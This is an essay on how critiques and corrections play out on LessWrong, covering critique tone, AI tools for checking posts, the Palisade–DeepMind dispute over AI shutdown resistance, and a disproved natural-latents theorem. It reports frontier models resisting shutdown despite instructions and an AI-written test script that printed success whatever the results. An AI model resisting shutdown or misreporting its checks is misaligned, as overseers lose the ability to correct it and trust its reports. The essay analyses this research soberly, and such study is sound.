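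Neither side counted the posts that authors withheld or the errors that Achmiz found. A useful test would compare how often authors post after receiving their first harsh comment with how often similar authors post without receiving one. The thread that Habryka and Davis discuss in most detail was about an essay on teaching and yeast, so it is weak evidence about how harsh critics affect alignment research.

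### How harsh may a critique be?

Critics who stay within the rules still face complaints about tone. Shah apologised to the learning-algorithms post's author for sounding confrontational, and explained that he blamed the community as a whole for the mistake. When he saw readers downvoting the post, he added a note saying he had not wanted them to.

titotal called the AI 2027 timelines model "bad" in the title of a critique. One blogger admired the analysis but thought the word served mainly to lower the forecast's prestige, and that readers would have understood the disagreement without it. Nanda generally prefers not to call other people's work bad, but defended the title because many people read nothing else, and titotal wanted to tell them that the model did not deserve its high standing. Another reader would have preferred a title about unjustified graphs, but someone else objected that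 this would misdescribe the critique, which had many other targets.

During the argument over Achmiz, Wei Dai, a long-standing LessWrong user, argued that a critic can hardly avoid giving offence, because strong criticism implies that its target deserves less status. Another participant thought that critics could almost always soften their tone and still give their real reasons. This may be true of the body of a critique, but a title has little room for reasons. Readers can't check a word like "Bad", but a gentler one could have left them thinking that the model needed only small repairs.

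### Checking posts with AI

AI models have made it much easier to look for errors. When Lorell published the new natural-latents theorem in October 2025, a commenter hoping for "cheap cred" asked Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to look for counterexamples. The theorem is about replacing a summary of some data with one that depends on only part of the data. In its simplest form, it guarantees that none of the new summary's errors will exceed five times the sum of the old summary's errors, so a single case above that limit would disprove it.

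Claude first wrote a program that tested four examples. The commenter then asked for a second program that would keep adjusting the numbers to try to break the limit. The search found no counterexample. The commenter reported that writing the comment took longer than any other part of the investigation.

The commenter had not read the code and advised others to generate their own. This caution was justified because the first program, though it reported whether each example passed, always ended by printing that all of them had verified the theorem, whatever the results. Lorell separately ran a numerical search on a small system and found no violation either. Such searches can expose a false theorem, but unlike a machine-checked proof, they can't establish that a theorem is true.

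Other tools review whole posts. Ozzie Gooen released one, RoastMyPost, on 17 December 2025 (*Announcing RoastMyPost*, 2025). It can import a post directly from LessWrong or the EA Forum, and it uses language models and ordinary code to check the post's facts, logic, mathematics, links and forecasts.

In the comments on *Announcing RoastMyPost*, one user described several false alarms. The user's post had quoted the AI 2027 scenario, and the fact check wrongly flagged the user for treating OpenBrain, the scenario's fictional company, as real. The fact check also misdescribed one of the scenario's endings. The fallacy check flagged GPT-5 and Grok 4 as nonexistent, although both had come out months earlier. Gooen confirmed that the fact checker produced a number of false alarms and had trouble telling real claims from fiction.

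These reports don't give an error rate, and newer models may do better. But even an accurate tool can produce mostly false alarms if most claims in a post are true. Suppose a post contains 100 claims, two of them false. A tool that catches both, and wrongly flags 5 percent of the rest, will raise about seven alarms, five of them mistaken. If the user pastes all seven into the comments, the user saves time, but the author has to work out which two are real. The user should therefore check the alarms before posting any.

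## When a critique and the original disagree, which holds up?

Critics make mistakes too, as FutureSearch did in its reply on AI forecasting. A correct critique can also mislead people who think it refutes more than it does. Both problems came up in 2025 and 2026, when two groups of researchers disagreed about why some AI models resist being shut down.

### What Palisade reported

Palisade Research is a nonprofit that studies how advanced AI models behave and briefs US policymakers about them. In May 2025 it reported on X that some models did not comply with a shutdown that interrupted their task. It published a longer account in July. Palisade gave each model some simple maths problems and told it partway through that its computer was about to shut down. OpenAI's o3 failed to comply in 79 of the first 100 runs. Three OpenAI models sometimes failed to comply even when Palisade had told them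 in advance to allow the shutdown.

Some readers took this as a sign that the models wanted to survive. The newsletter Import AI (2025) covered the finding under the line "Increasingly smart systems really want to preserve themselves". Palisade, however, wrote in July that it could not say why the models behaved this way, and that they often gave the unfinished task as their reason. It also tested the survival idea by warning models that they would never run again after the shutdown, and all the models it tested then resisted more often. Palisade thought this suggested that models can act to survive in some circumstances, though it added that the models had probably recognised the scenario as fiction.

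### DeepMind's experiment on wording

Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which studies what goes on inside AI models, replied with *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity*. They proposed a more ordinary explanation. The user had told the model to solve the problems and to allow a shutdown that would stop it from solving them, without making clear which mattered more. Rohin Shah, who had objected to the learning-algorithms post in 2020, suggested the investigation.

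Palisade had not yet released its code, so the team rebuilt the test from published transcripts. The team then varied the instructions to Gemini 2.5 Pro and tried the clearest ones on OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini. The table shows the share of episodes in which the model complied immediately. Each row covers 1,000 episodes for Gemini or 500 for an OpenAI model.

| Situation | Gemini 2.5 Pro | o3 and o4-mini |
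|---|---|---|
| No advance warning | 7% | – |
| Warned, and told to comply | 84% | – |
| Told that shutdown takes priority | 100% | 100% |
| Also told that the model will be wiped and replaced | 100% | 100% |
| Shutdown comes only after the task | 100% | 100% |

The last two rows test most directly whether the models value survival. A model that valued its own existence should have resisted more when it learned that a newer model would replace it, and also after it finished the task. None of the three models did either. The replacement warning is a little hard to interpret, though, because it also gives the model a reason for the shutdown. The philosopher David Thorstad (2026) reads it as a reason in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, and a model may comply more readily with a request that makes sense.

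The 7 percent in the first row is less alarming than it looks. Nobody had yet asked Gemini to allow the shutdown, and Google DeepMind counted an episode as compliant only if the model's next action let the shutdown go ahead. Palisade counted only successful interference as resistance, so a model that did something else first and then complied would fail DeepMind's test and pass Palisade's.

Suppose that in 100 episodes a model complies at once 70 times, complies after a short delay 20 times and successfully resists 10 times. DeepMind would report 70 percent compliance, and Palisade would report 10 percent resistance. Both would be right, but a reader who saw only these figures might think they disagreed. This may be why Palisade found in its July tests that Gemini always complied when told to, while DeepMind reported 84 percent compliance.

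### How much do zero failures prove?

A model that never fails in 1,000 episodes may still fail in the next one. If its true failure rate is p and the episodes are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in n episodes is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5 percent gives the highest failure rate that the result leaves open at 95 percent confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

This is about 0.3 percent for Gemini's 1,000 episodes and about 0.6 percent for 500 episodes. These rates are low for an experiment, but a company that ran the same task a million times a day could still see up to 3,000 failures a day at the first rate and 6,000 at the second.

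The calculation also applies only to these models, with these instructions, in this test. DeepMind's researchers made no broader claim, and wrote that resistance could plausibly return in a modified version of the test or appear in a large enough sample of the same one.

### Why did Palisade's clearer prompts work less well?

Palisade had already tried clearer instructions, because people had raised the same objection after its thread in May. One version told the model to allow the shutdown even if the task was unfinished. OpenAI's codex-mini still resisted in 47 percent of runs. The firmest version added that allowing the shutdown "should take priority over literally any other instruction", and resistance fell but did not disappear in every model.

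DeepMind's team ran Palisade's prompts in its own version of the test and confirmed that they worked less well than DeepMind's prompts. One difference is that DeepMind's prompts also told the model how to comply. The researchers had noticed that Gemini sometimes took no action, apparently as a way of accepting the shutdown, and their strict measure counted that as a failure. Such inaction can't fully explain the gap, since Palisade would not have counted it as resistance. DeepMind changed the statement of priority and the explanation of how to comply at the same time, so its results can't show how much each contributed.

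Another wording that worked came from a LessWrong commenter, who suspected that the models were behaving as if they were still in training, where an automatic checker rewards them for completed tasks. So the new instructions described a scoring system in which, after a shutdown notice, the model earned points only for letting the shutdown happen. o3 and o4-mini complied in all 100 runs, and codex-mini in 99. The commenter had refined the wording on o4-mini and codex-mini, so the o3 result is the fairest test.

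But wording that removes a behaviour does not prove that the old wording confused the model. Someone who keeps typing through a fire alarm may not know whether the drill applies to them, or may know that it does and care more about a deadline. A firmer order would make them leave in either case, so their leaving would not show why they had stayed.

DeepMind's direct evidence of confusion came from Gemini's written reasoning. In 33 percent of the episodes where Gemini received no warning and did not comply, its reasoning included speculation about whether the shutdown message was part of the challenge. The share was 89 percent when it received a warning and still did not comply. Gemini classified the reasoning, and people checked a sample. The researchers did not give these shares for episodes in which Gemini complied. If the speculation was just as common in those episodes, it would not explain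 why Gemini complied in some and not others. OpenAI doesn't show users its models' full reasoning, so the team had no such evidence for o3 and o4-mini.

Commenters disagreed about whether the original warning was ambiguous. One compared it to telling a student before a quiz to let go of their pen if someone comes to take it, which few students would find hard to follow. A DeepMind author compared it instead to an escape room where a voice announces that picking up the key will end the game early. A player could reasonably take the announcement for part of the puzzle, especially when the official task is as easy as these maths problems were. However, a Palisade researcher later reported that harder problems made almost no difference to how often models resisted, which counts against the part of the explanation that relies on the problems being suspiciously easy.

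### Does the result still say anything about instrumental goals?

The longest argument under DeepMind's post was about what the result means for future systems. An instrumental goal is something an agent pursues because it helps with another goal. Staying switched on is a standard example, because it makes almost any task easier to finish. Many AI safety researchers expect capable systems to resist shutdown for this reason, even if they have no fear of death.

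One commenter thought that DeepMind had explained the behaviour without making it less worrying. A model that resists shutdown because it would otherwise fail its task has worked out that staying on is useful, which is the reasoning people expect to become dangerous in more capable systems. An instruction can block one consequence of that reasoning, but no prompt can list them all. The commenter guessed that DeepMind's wording would stop a model from resisting shutdown but not from, say, reporting its user to the government.

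One of the DeepMind authors answered that a model might resist shutdown because it would end the task the model has just received, or because the model has learned in training to preserve itself whatever the task. The author thought the first, narrower tendency was enough to explain everything in the experiment, and therefore no longer saw the experiment as evidence for the general one.

An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20 percent chance that a model has the general tendency. She expects a model with the tendency to resist in 85 percent of tests like Palisade's, and a model without it to resist in 80 percent, just to finish the task. Seeing the model resist once should raise her estimate only to 21 percent. It would rise much more if she had expected resistance to be rare in models without the tendency.

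The commenter saw no important difference between the two tendencies, because a model that works out in every task that it should stay on will act much like one with a permanent drive to stay on. The first model only has to infer that staying on helps with most tasks.

The DeepMind author cared most about whether developers could still control such a model. The author argued that developers can probably prevent the worst long-term behaviour if they can give the model plain-language constraints that override its task. Another participant then asked whether a general instruction to obey the user's intent, with no mention of shutdown, would have fixed Palisade's test. The author did not think so, because the model would not know what the user intended in such a strange situation. That answer weakens the author's case, since developers can't foresee every strange situation in which a model will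 have to guess the user's intent.

A Palisade researcher recalled that the experiment grew out of an internal request for demonstrations of instrumental goals. The researcher added that the result was not really such a demonstration, but was surprising enough to share.

### The larger study and an independent replication

Palisade's researchers later published a much larger study in a peer-reviewed journal. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2026) covers more than 100,000 trials with thirteen models. The title now gives the unfinished task as the cause, which fits DeepMind's finding that models complied once the task was over. xAI's Grok 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes resisted too, so the problem was not limited to OpenAI's models.

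The results partly supported both sides. Resistance depended on how strong and clear the instruction was, as DeepMind had argued. But some models resisted in up to 97 percent of trials (plus or minus about one percentage point) despite an explicit instruction not to interfere.

In the study's figures that Thorstad cites, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4 resisted shutdown in 88 to 95 percent of trials when they had no instruction to comply. When the user's message included such an instruction, the rate fell to zero for GPT-5 and 2 percent for o3, but only to 72 percent for Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted in 67 percent of trials when the message added that the shutdown should go ahead even if it interrupted the task. Its rate fell to 2 percent only with the instruction about absolute priority.

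Thorstad concludes that the problem lies largely with Grok 4, and that most of the results for the other twelve models could count as evidence against widespread resistance. This goes too far, because the rates also depend on where the instruction appears. When the instruction to comply was in the system prompt, which holds a developer's standing instructions and comes before the user's message, o4-mini resisted in 23.4 percent of Palisade's trials. Thorstad's criticism of the study's scope is stronger, because the study used only one kind of task, in which the models could not have done any serious harm.

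The effect of the system prompt also fits poorly with DeepMind's explanation. OpenAI trains its models to put a developer's instructions above a user's. If the models were unsure which instruction took priority, moving the shutdown instruction to the system prompt should have made them more likely to obey it. But Schlatter and colleagues were surprised to find that models were consistently less likely to obey it there.

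In December 2025, someone with no stake in the argument checked both sides' results during a one-week project sprint run by BlueDot, an organisation that teaches AI safety. The participant ran Palisade's code on o4-mini, with the instruction to comply in the system prompt. The model resisted in about 15 of 100 runs, so the effect clearly appeared again. Palisade's rate of 23.4 percent is just outside the replication's margin of error of 8 to 22 percent, so the two set-ups may have differed slightly.

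The participant then adapted DeepMind's wording to Palisade's test, and o4-mini complied in all 100 runs. This was a useful check because DeepMind had used its own reconstruction of the test and its own measure of compliance, and the wording now worked with Palisade's versions of both. If the true rate of resistance were 15 percent, the chance of seeing none in 100 runs would be less than one in ten million. But the true rate could still be as high as 3 percent, and the participant tested only one model.

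### How readers misread the critique

People on LessWrong soon simplified DeepMind's reply when they summarised it. In an argument about old predictions of AI behaviour, one commenter wrote that Nanda had found the models to be basically confused, and took this as evidence against the theory that smarter AI systems tend to resist human control. A Palisade researcher called that summary badly oversimplified, and pointed to the results on harder problems and the system prompt.

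A member of Palisade later wrote on LessWrong that people were very confused about what DeepMind had shown. The writer had talked to Nanda, and both thought much of the resistance came from something like a drive to complete tasks, not a general wish to survive. According to the writer, Palisade had never claimed otherwise, so DeepMind had ruled out an explanation Palisade did not hold.

This is mostly fair. Palisade never settled on survival as the cause in its July account. But it reported a test of the idea and described the result as a sign of survival-oriented behaviour in some circumstances, so DeepMind had good reason to examine the idea.

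Jeffrey Ladish, Palisade's executive director, returned to the dispute in May 2026 in *All Compute Is Food*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. He called Nanda's point about survival a good clarification, but was frustrated that people had concluded there was no problem. He accepted some of the blame, because DeepMind had begun its investigation when only Palisade's thread was public. He thought that the models usually understood they should allow the shutdown, but that they put the task first anyway. He said he would accept that Palisade had been wrong about this if someone showed that the models were merely confused.

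Ladish also said that Palisade had tried DeepMind's exact prompts and that some models still resisted, though he did not name the models or give rates. His claim need not contradict DeepMind's perfect scores, which covered only three models.

The Palisade member's comment on LessWrong raised a more general problem. With so many possible prompts, a determined researcher can probably find one that produces a given behaviour and another that removes it. A single demonstration is therefore stronger evidence if the researchers found it quickly. According to the comment, Palisade had found the resistance on roughly its second attempt, but outsiders had no way of knowing that.

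The same caution applies to DeepMind's fix. Its researchers adjusted their wording after watching Gemini fail, so a perfect score on Gemini is weaker evidence than it sounds. The scores for o3 and o4-mini are better evidence because the team tested them with the same wording and didn't adjust it again.

In *Help keep AI under human control*, its appeal for donations for 2026, Palisade Research acknowledged that such demonstrations reveal less than one would like about when and why models behave as they do. It also told donors that some models had resisted even when explicitly instructed not to, but did not mention that clearer wording had stopped the resistance in several of them.

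### Which claims survived

Neither DeepMind's reply nor the replication overturned Palisade's basic finding that some models resist a shutdown that interrupts their task, even when instructed to allow it. DeepMind corrected many readers' inference that the models were pursuing survival as an end in itself. It also narrowed Palisade's claim that clear instructions don't solve the problem, by showing that the right wording can solve it for o3 and o4-mini.

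Some of the claims that people argued over were made by neither side. Palisade had not said that the models of 2025 were dangerous, and wrote in July that they posed no significant threat. DeepMind's team had not said that models lack any preference for staying on, or that the original result was harmless. The team called the result a legitimate concern, but saw it more as a risk of accidents from unclear instructions than as a sign of models pursuing their own aims.

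The two sides still disagree about whether the models misunderstood their instructions or understood them but prioritized the task. Nobody has explained why the system prompt made resistance worse. The experiments can't settle whether resistance in order to finish one task is an early form of something more general, because the model got its task from the prompt in all of them.

A reader of DeepMind's post suggested, as a further test, giving a model a goal through training and seeing whether it resists shutdown when no instruction tells it to pursue that goal. One of the DeepMind authors expected stronger resistance in that case.

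## Do authors correct the post itself?

Both sides in the shutdown dispute could keep most of what they had written. That is harder with a false theorem, because a single counterexample disproves it. The authors then have to decide how openly to admit the error and whether to edit the page where later readers will find the theorem.

In October 2025, John Wentworth and David Lorell quickly admitted, in detailed comments, that a theorem in their post was false. Ten months later, the post itself still presented the theorem without a warning.

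### What the theorem was for

Wentworth and Lorell study when two minds can understand each other's concepts. *Natural Latents* (2025) considers two minds that make the same predictions but explain them with different hidden variables, or latents. It proves that one mind's latent can always be translated into the other's terms if it meets two conditions. In principle, people could then translate some of an AI's concepts into their own.

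A natural latent is a latent that meets two conditions. The first is mediation. In a container of gas that has settled to an even temperature, an observer who knows the temperature learns nothing more about one part of the gas from the detailed state of a distant part. The second is redundancy, which means that the observer can work out the temperature from either part alone.

The authors distinguish two kinds of redundancy. Under deterministic redundancy, the stricter kind, each observation alone must determine the latent's value. Under stochastic redundancy, each observation alone only has to give as much information about the latent as both do together. Suppose someone rolls a biased die 500 times, and then another 500 times. Either batch gives about the same estimate of the bias, but neither reveals its tenth decimal place. The bias therefore roughly meets the stochastic condition but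 fails the deterministic one.

Loose natural latents are easier to look for in data, but Wentworth and Lorell got stronger results from strict ones. They wanted to prove that wherever a loose natural latent exists, a strict one also exists, with errors not much larger. In April 2025 they offered $500 for a proof.

Four months later they thought they had one themselves. Its first part was a smaller theorem, which johnswentworth (Wentworth's username) and Lorell (2025) published on 21 August in *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)*. The theorem starts with two observations, X₁ and X₂, and a latent Λ that approximately meets the loose redundancy condition. Wentworth and Lorell then replace Λ with a new variable, Λ′, by resampling. They look only at X₂, work out how likely each value of Λ is given that observation, and draw a value at random according to those probabilities.

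Because Λ′ comes from X₂ alone, X₁ adds no information about Λ′ once X₂ is known. The theorem is about the other direction, where X₁ alone should give almost as much information about Λ′ as both observations do. The authors claimed that if each of the original redundancy errors is at most ε, the new error is at most 9ε.

They measured these errors with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares a probability distribution P with a substitute Q:

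D(P‖Q) = Σ P ln(P/Q)

The sum runs over all possible outcomes. It is zero when P and Q agree, and large when Q gives a very low probability to an outcome much more likely under P. Here P predicts the latent from both observations, and Q predicts it from only one.

### The three steps of the proof

In step 1, the authors replace the latent Λ with a variable that equals Λ with small probability p and is otherwise blank. This multiplies every error by p, so if p is 0.001, an error of 0.5 becomes 0.0005. The ratios between the errors stay the same. Any counterexample to the theorem would therefore give another in which all the errors are tiny, so the authors only had to rule out counterexamples of that kind.

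In step 2, they replace the KL divergence with an approximation for tiny errors:

D(P‖Q) ≈ 2Σ(√P − √Q)²

They do this because KL divergence doesn't behave like a distance. The divergence from A to C can be much larger than the sum of the divergences from A to B and from B to C. The approximation is twice the square of the straight-line distance between points whose coordinates are the square roots of the probabilities.

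In step 3, they get from one end of the problem to the other in three legs, each at most √(ε/2) long. The total length is therefore at most 3√(ε/2). Squaring this and doubling it gives 9ε.

The authors also searched numerically for the worst case. The largest error they reported was about 8ε, just inside the limit, and they expected a better proof to lower the limit to 4ε. Both the algebra and the numerical search seemed to support the theorem.

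### Why step 2 fails

Jeremy Gillen was uneasy about the proof from early on, and wrote in a comment that step 1 felt like magic and was therefore a little suspicious, while everything else made sense. Step 1 turned out to be correct, but combining it with step 2 caused the problem.

The approximation in step 2 works when P and Q give each outcome nearly the same probability. If a coin lands heads with probability 0.5 under P and 0.49 under Q, the KL divergence and the approximation are both about 0.0002. But step 1 makes the differences between the probabilities small by shrinking the probabilities themselves, so if one was 100 times the other before, it still is afterwards.

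Suppose an outcome has probability z under P and z/100 under Q, and all the remaining probability goes to one other outcome. When z is small, the two formulas give:

D(P‖Q) ≈ z ln 100 − 0.99z ≈ 3.62z

2Σ(√P − √Q)² ≈ 2(√z − √z/10)² = 1.62z

Shrinking z from a thousandth to a billionth makes both the divergence and its approximation a million times smaller, but the divergence is still more than twice as large. The gap grows without limit as Q gives the outcome a lower probability, because the divergence keeps rising while the approximation never exceeds about 2z.

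At first the authors were not sure that this was fatal, because the term they had neglected shrinks to zero. But the divergence shrinks to zero at the same rate, so the neglected term remains just as large a share of the total. By their next update they agreed that the approximation needs P and Q to be nearly equal and that step 1 doesn't make them so.

### From a gap to a counterexample

Gillen and Alfred Harwood found a counterexample before they found the gap in the proof, so the conclusion itself was false. They described their work in January 2026 in *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent*. They had planned to try for the $500 themselves, as part of a project with the research group Dovetail, but the authors published their proof just before the pair began. They then decided to study the proof and improve its limit. They found the flaw after about 20 hours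 and spent several more days checking it.

They spent much of that effort doubting their own result. When the program reported errors above the limit, Gillen was convinced that rounding was the cause and spent a full day looking for it in the code. The authors had seen similar cases in their own search and dismissed them for the same reason, as one author admitted under *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)*.

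Rounding was a sensible suspicion. The counterexamples depend on extremely unlikely events, and ordinary computer arithmetic keeps only about 16 digits. One of the authors' later examples used a value of 10⁻⁹¹, which vanishes when a computer adds it to a number like 0.25. Gillen and Harwood therefore switched to sympy, a software library that can calculate with far more digits, and the violation was still there. The new error was more than 10 times the larger of the two original errors. (They later found that sympy sometimes lost precision too, and moved to Mathematica.)

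With Lorell's help, they then strengthened the counterexamples until the ratio had no upper limit, so replacing the 9 with a larger number would not fix the result.

For a simpler counterexample, suppose an alarm rings on one night in a trillion. When it rings, a light comes on half the time, and the light never comes on otherwise. X₁ and Λ both record whether the light came on, and X₂ records whether the alarm rang. Someone who knows whether the light came on knows Λ exactly. Someone who knows only whether the alarm rang is unsure about Λ only when it rang, which is so rare that this error is tiny.

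Now resample from the alarm. When it rings, a coin toss decides whether Λ′ is "on" or "off". Sometimes the light stays dark and the coin says "on", a combination that never occurred with the original Λ. An observer who sees only the dark light would have given it about one chance in four trillion. The KL divergence punishes that kind of surprise severely. If s is the probability that the alarm rings, the errors are approximately:

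original error = s ln 2

new error = (s/4)(1 + ln(1/s))

At one night in a trillion, the new error is about 10.3 times the original, which exceeds the limit of 9. At one in a trillion trillion, it is about 20 times. The theorem requires every combination to have a nonzero probability, but giving the impossible ones a tiny one barely changes these figures.

A commenter on Lorell's follow-up post, *Resampling Conserves Redundancy & Mediation (Approximately) Under the Jensen-Shannon Divergence*, suggested the same explanation in general terms. Such combinations hardly count in the original errors, which are averages over the original distribution, but they count for much more in the new error, which is an average over the resampled distribution.

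### Eight updates in the comments

The authors thanked Gillen and Harwood, and one author set aside the day to check the objection. Under it they posted eight updates, numbered 0 to 7, which included the code they had used to extend the counterexample. By update 3 they thought it more than 80 percent likely that the flaw was fatal for "a pretty big chunk of our theory".

Working in public also helped the two pairs sort out smaller confusions. Gillen and Harwood had reported another example with a ratio of about 9.8, but an author recalculated it and got about 3.4. The results differed because the critics had divided by the largest of the original errors, while the author had divided by their sum. Even the lower figure surprised the authors, whose earlier search had suggested a ratio of about 1 for this kind of comparison.

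In the later updates, the authors tried to repair the theorem. In update 5 they proposed a new conjecture about applying several conditions to a distribution in turn. In update 6 they reported that Lorell had found numerical counterexamples to its most general version. In update 7 they proved a narrower version, working with a language model. This result bounds an error averaged over the original distribution, so it did not restore the lost theorem.

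The thread is an unusually complete record of people changing their minds, but a later reader has to read all of it. Someone who stops at update 5 will read a conjecture without learning that its authors had partly given it up by update 6.

### The theorem built on top of it

Wentworth and Lorell had already used the resampling theorem. On 22 August 2025, the day after they published it, they posted the larger result they had been working towards, *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*. (The symbol ∃ means "there exists".)

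The larger proof begins by resampling a loose natural latent so that it meets one redundancy condition exactly. The authors then look for a latent that is at least as good on every condition and can't be improved on one without getting worse on another. Finally, they merge values of this latent that lead to the same predictions, which leaves a latent that one observation determines completely. They needed the resampling theorem twice, to show that the first step does little harm to redundancy or mediation. Without the theorem, they no longer had a starting point with small errors.

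Because of this result, they had closed the bounty, expected to largely abandon the loose definition, and thought that basically all their later work on natural latents would build on the theorem. One commenter, who had begun to worry that the whole research programme was stuck, welcomed the theorem as a sign that it could still make progress.

The objection did not affect Wentworth and Lorell's paper on translation, dated 5 September, about six weeks earlier, because its theorems use the strict conditions from the start and don't involve resampling. But they lost the link between the two definitions, so a researcher who found a loose natural latent in a dataset could no longer assume that a strict one existed nearby.

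LessWrong has no way to pass a correction along such a chain. The resampling post's list of later posts leads readers to the larger theorem, but a flaw in the first post doesn't trigger a warning on the second. Somebody has to remember the connection and edit each page. The same two people had written both posts. If strangers had built on the theorem, they might not have heard about the flaw.

### Two repairs

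Lorell published the first repair on 31 October 2025, about two weeks after the objection. It uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares P and Q with their average instead of with each other. The average gives every outcome at least half the probability that P or Q gives it, so the logarithm for a single outcome cannot exceed ln 2. This limits how much an outcome can add to the divergence, even if P or Q gives it a one-in-a-trillion chance.

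The square root of the Jensen–Shannon divergence is also a true distance, so Lorell could add up the legs of the journey without an approximation. If the original errors are all ε, the new redundancy and mediation errors are each at most:

(2√ε + √ε)² = 9ε

The 9 was back, and it now covered mediation as well. But this is a different theorem, because it uses a new measure instead of the KL divergence, which nearly all of the authors' earlier work uses. Lorell wasn't sure whether they should switch to the new measure everywhere. One commenter thought people often use KL when they only want to know how different two distributions are, which is not what it measures. Another defended KL for this research because it measures how much worse predictions of the world are when they come from the wrong model.

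The larger theorem was still unproven. Harwood posted further results in a quick take in November. By January, Gillen and Harwood had found neither a proof nor a counterexample. In their numerical searches, the total error of the best strict latent was never more than about 1.82 times that of the best loose one, so they believed the theorem was true. They guessed that an automated theorem prover might settle it within a year or two.

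Seven months later, on 11 August 2026, Lorell published a proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, after about a month of work with language models. It shows that for any two observations with finitely many possible values, there is always a strict latent whose total error is at most 1,771 times that of any loose one. Lorell did not write the proof out in prose because it was too ugly, so people can rely on it without learning much about why the theorem is true.

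A commenter raised the worry that a computer can confirm a proof of a statement nobody meant to prove. Another reader could answer this, having written a formal version of the same conjecture without AI before Lorell's post. That reader could now prove this version from Lorell's files with a little extra code.

The worry was still fair. A third reader produced a Lean proof for any number of observations, then noticed that although every step was correct, the proof covered a weaker kind of natural latent than intended. The reader soon extended it to the intended kind.

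Other people reduced the constant to 698 and later to 96. For a short time after 698 was announced, the theorem that other users would import still had 1,771 in it, although the new files contained a proof for 698. A commenter's AI model found the mismatch. The best possible constant is probably far lower than 96, though one reader found that it must be at least 1.948.

None of this rescues the resampling theorem. Lorell reached the larger result by another route, and the counterexamples to the smaller one still stand.

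### Where a reader can see the correction

By August 2026, four pages told different parts of this story.

| Page | Is its main claim true? | Where the correction appears |
|---|---|---|
| Resampling post, August 2025 | No | In the comments |
| Larger theorem, August 2025 | Yes, but the proof on the page fails | Notice at the top |
| Bounty post, April 2025 | It announced a solution too early | Edited note at the top |
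| Lorell's follow-up, October 2025 | Yes, with a different measure of error | Opening lines admit the earlier error |

The post for the larger theorem, which turned out to be true, opens with a notice that one step was invalid, that the authors could not repair it, and that a new proof exists. The resampling theorem is false, but its post had no notice on 19 August 2026. A reader who arrived from a search engine would see a clear statement, a complete proof and a graph that appears to confirm it.

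The notice also took a long time to appear. One saved copy of the larger theorem's page has no notice, though it already lists Gillen and Harwood's post of 8 January 2026. The authors had known about the flaw for nearly three months by then. A copy of *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* from 16 August has the notice. The authors may have added the whole notice when they could report the proof, or added the warning earlier and the news of the proof later.

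They have not explained why they left the resampling post unchanged. They discussed the error at length directly below the post, so they plainly weren't hiding it. In October they still hoped to rescue much of the theory, and authors who expect to fix an error soon may prefer to announce the error and the fix together. They may also have felt that the comments were enough. Most people who followed this work closely probably did see the comments, but other readers needed a warning more.

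### What each kind of amendment tells a later reader

A notice at the top reaches the most people, since even those who skim the page will see it, but how much it helps depends on the wording. The notice on the larger theorem does not name the faulty step, and the post still cites the resampling theorem further down as something the authors have shown. A reader could reasonably conclude that the new proof has settled everything, including the resampling theorem, which is false.

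The note on the bounty post is shorter and more confusing. On 22 August 2025 the authors announced that the bounty was closed because they had solved the problem themselves. They later added "Nope, nevermind." They didn't date the addition or say whether they were still offering the $500.

An edit inside the text works well for a small mistake, especially if the author dates it, as FutureSearch did in its reply on AI forecasting. The 2020 post on learning algorithms also has a bracketed note. Authors also use dated edits to add new material. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures*, a 2024 post, has a section marked as added on 9 July. Readers can tell which part is new, but the heading omits the year, so they have to check when the post came out.

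This approach is less useful when the rest of the argument depends on the error. Wentworth and Lorell could not have fixed the resampling post by changing one line of step 2, because step 3 and the theorem depend on it. They would have had to remove most of the post or put a warning at the top.

Readers have to do the most work when authors accept an objection only in the comments. Gillen and Harwood, who had found the flaw in somebody else's post, handled a much smaller problem in their own post this way. In *Small Steps* they suggested a way to prove the larger theorem. They had noticed that there is always a strict latent whose error is at most the smallest of three quantities: the information that the two observations share, and the uncertainty that remains about each observation once the other is known. The theorem would follow if every loose latent had an error of at least some fixed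 fraction of that smallest quantity.

A reader replied with a case in which this cannot work. Two strings of 200 random bits have identical first 100 bits, and their other bits are unrelated. The shared bits form a perfect natural latent, with an error of zero. But the strings share 100 bits of information, and each still has 100 unknown bits once the other is known. All three quantities therefore equal 100, and the error is smaller than any fixed fraction of that. Harwood agreed with the reader, but a saved copy of the post still suggests the approach without mentioning the problem.

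The post had only presented the idea as something to try, so this omission is much less serious than leaving up a false theorem, though somebody could still waste a few days on the idea. Something similar happened in the comments on the bounty post, where one participant advised another not to build the latent as a direct function of the observations. The adviser later agreed that this was wrong in exactly the way the other participant had said. But the advice still comes first in the thread, so anyone who acts on it before reading further will start with the wrong approach.

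A silent change gives new readers the improved version, but people who read the old one have no reason to come back. The AI 2027 team once updated its model without announcing the change. Silent changes are also the hardest to count, because an outsider needs an old copy of the page to find one.

A successor post gives authors room to explain what went wrong and offer something better, but it helps only people who open it. Readers of the resampling post see the title of Lorell's October post in the list of links. That title repeats the old one almost word for word and adds mediation and the name of another divergence, so the new post looks like an extension of a sound result.

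LessWrong's annual review gives authors another chance to revisit their old posts, but they don't need to wait for it. A useful notice on the resampling post would take two sentences, saying that step 2 fails and the theorem is false for the KL divergence, and linking to the version that holds for the Jensen–Shannon divergence. Lorell and Wentworth had published all of this by the end of October 2025, so they would only have had to copy it to the top of the page.

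## Do votes and curation show readers the error or the correction?

If a page has no warning, readers can still check its karma and whether moderators curated it. In August 2020, both were misleading for a post about a DeepMind experiment. It became the highest-scoring post ever by Alignment Forum karma, and moderators curated it, although the experiment gave little support to the post's main conclusion.

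The post, published on LessWrong on 12 August, summarised an interview with Matt Botvinick, DeepMind's director of neuroscience research, and a 2018 paper from his group. The researchers had trained a neural network with a memory on a series of similar tasks, using reinforcement learning, which rewards a system for good results. After they froze the network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, it still got better at each new task as it practised. Botvinick described this as a second learning algorithm emerging from the first.

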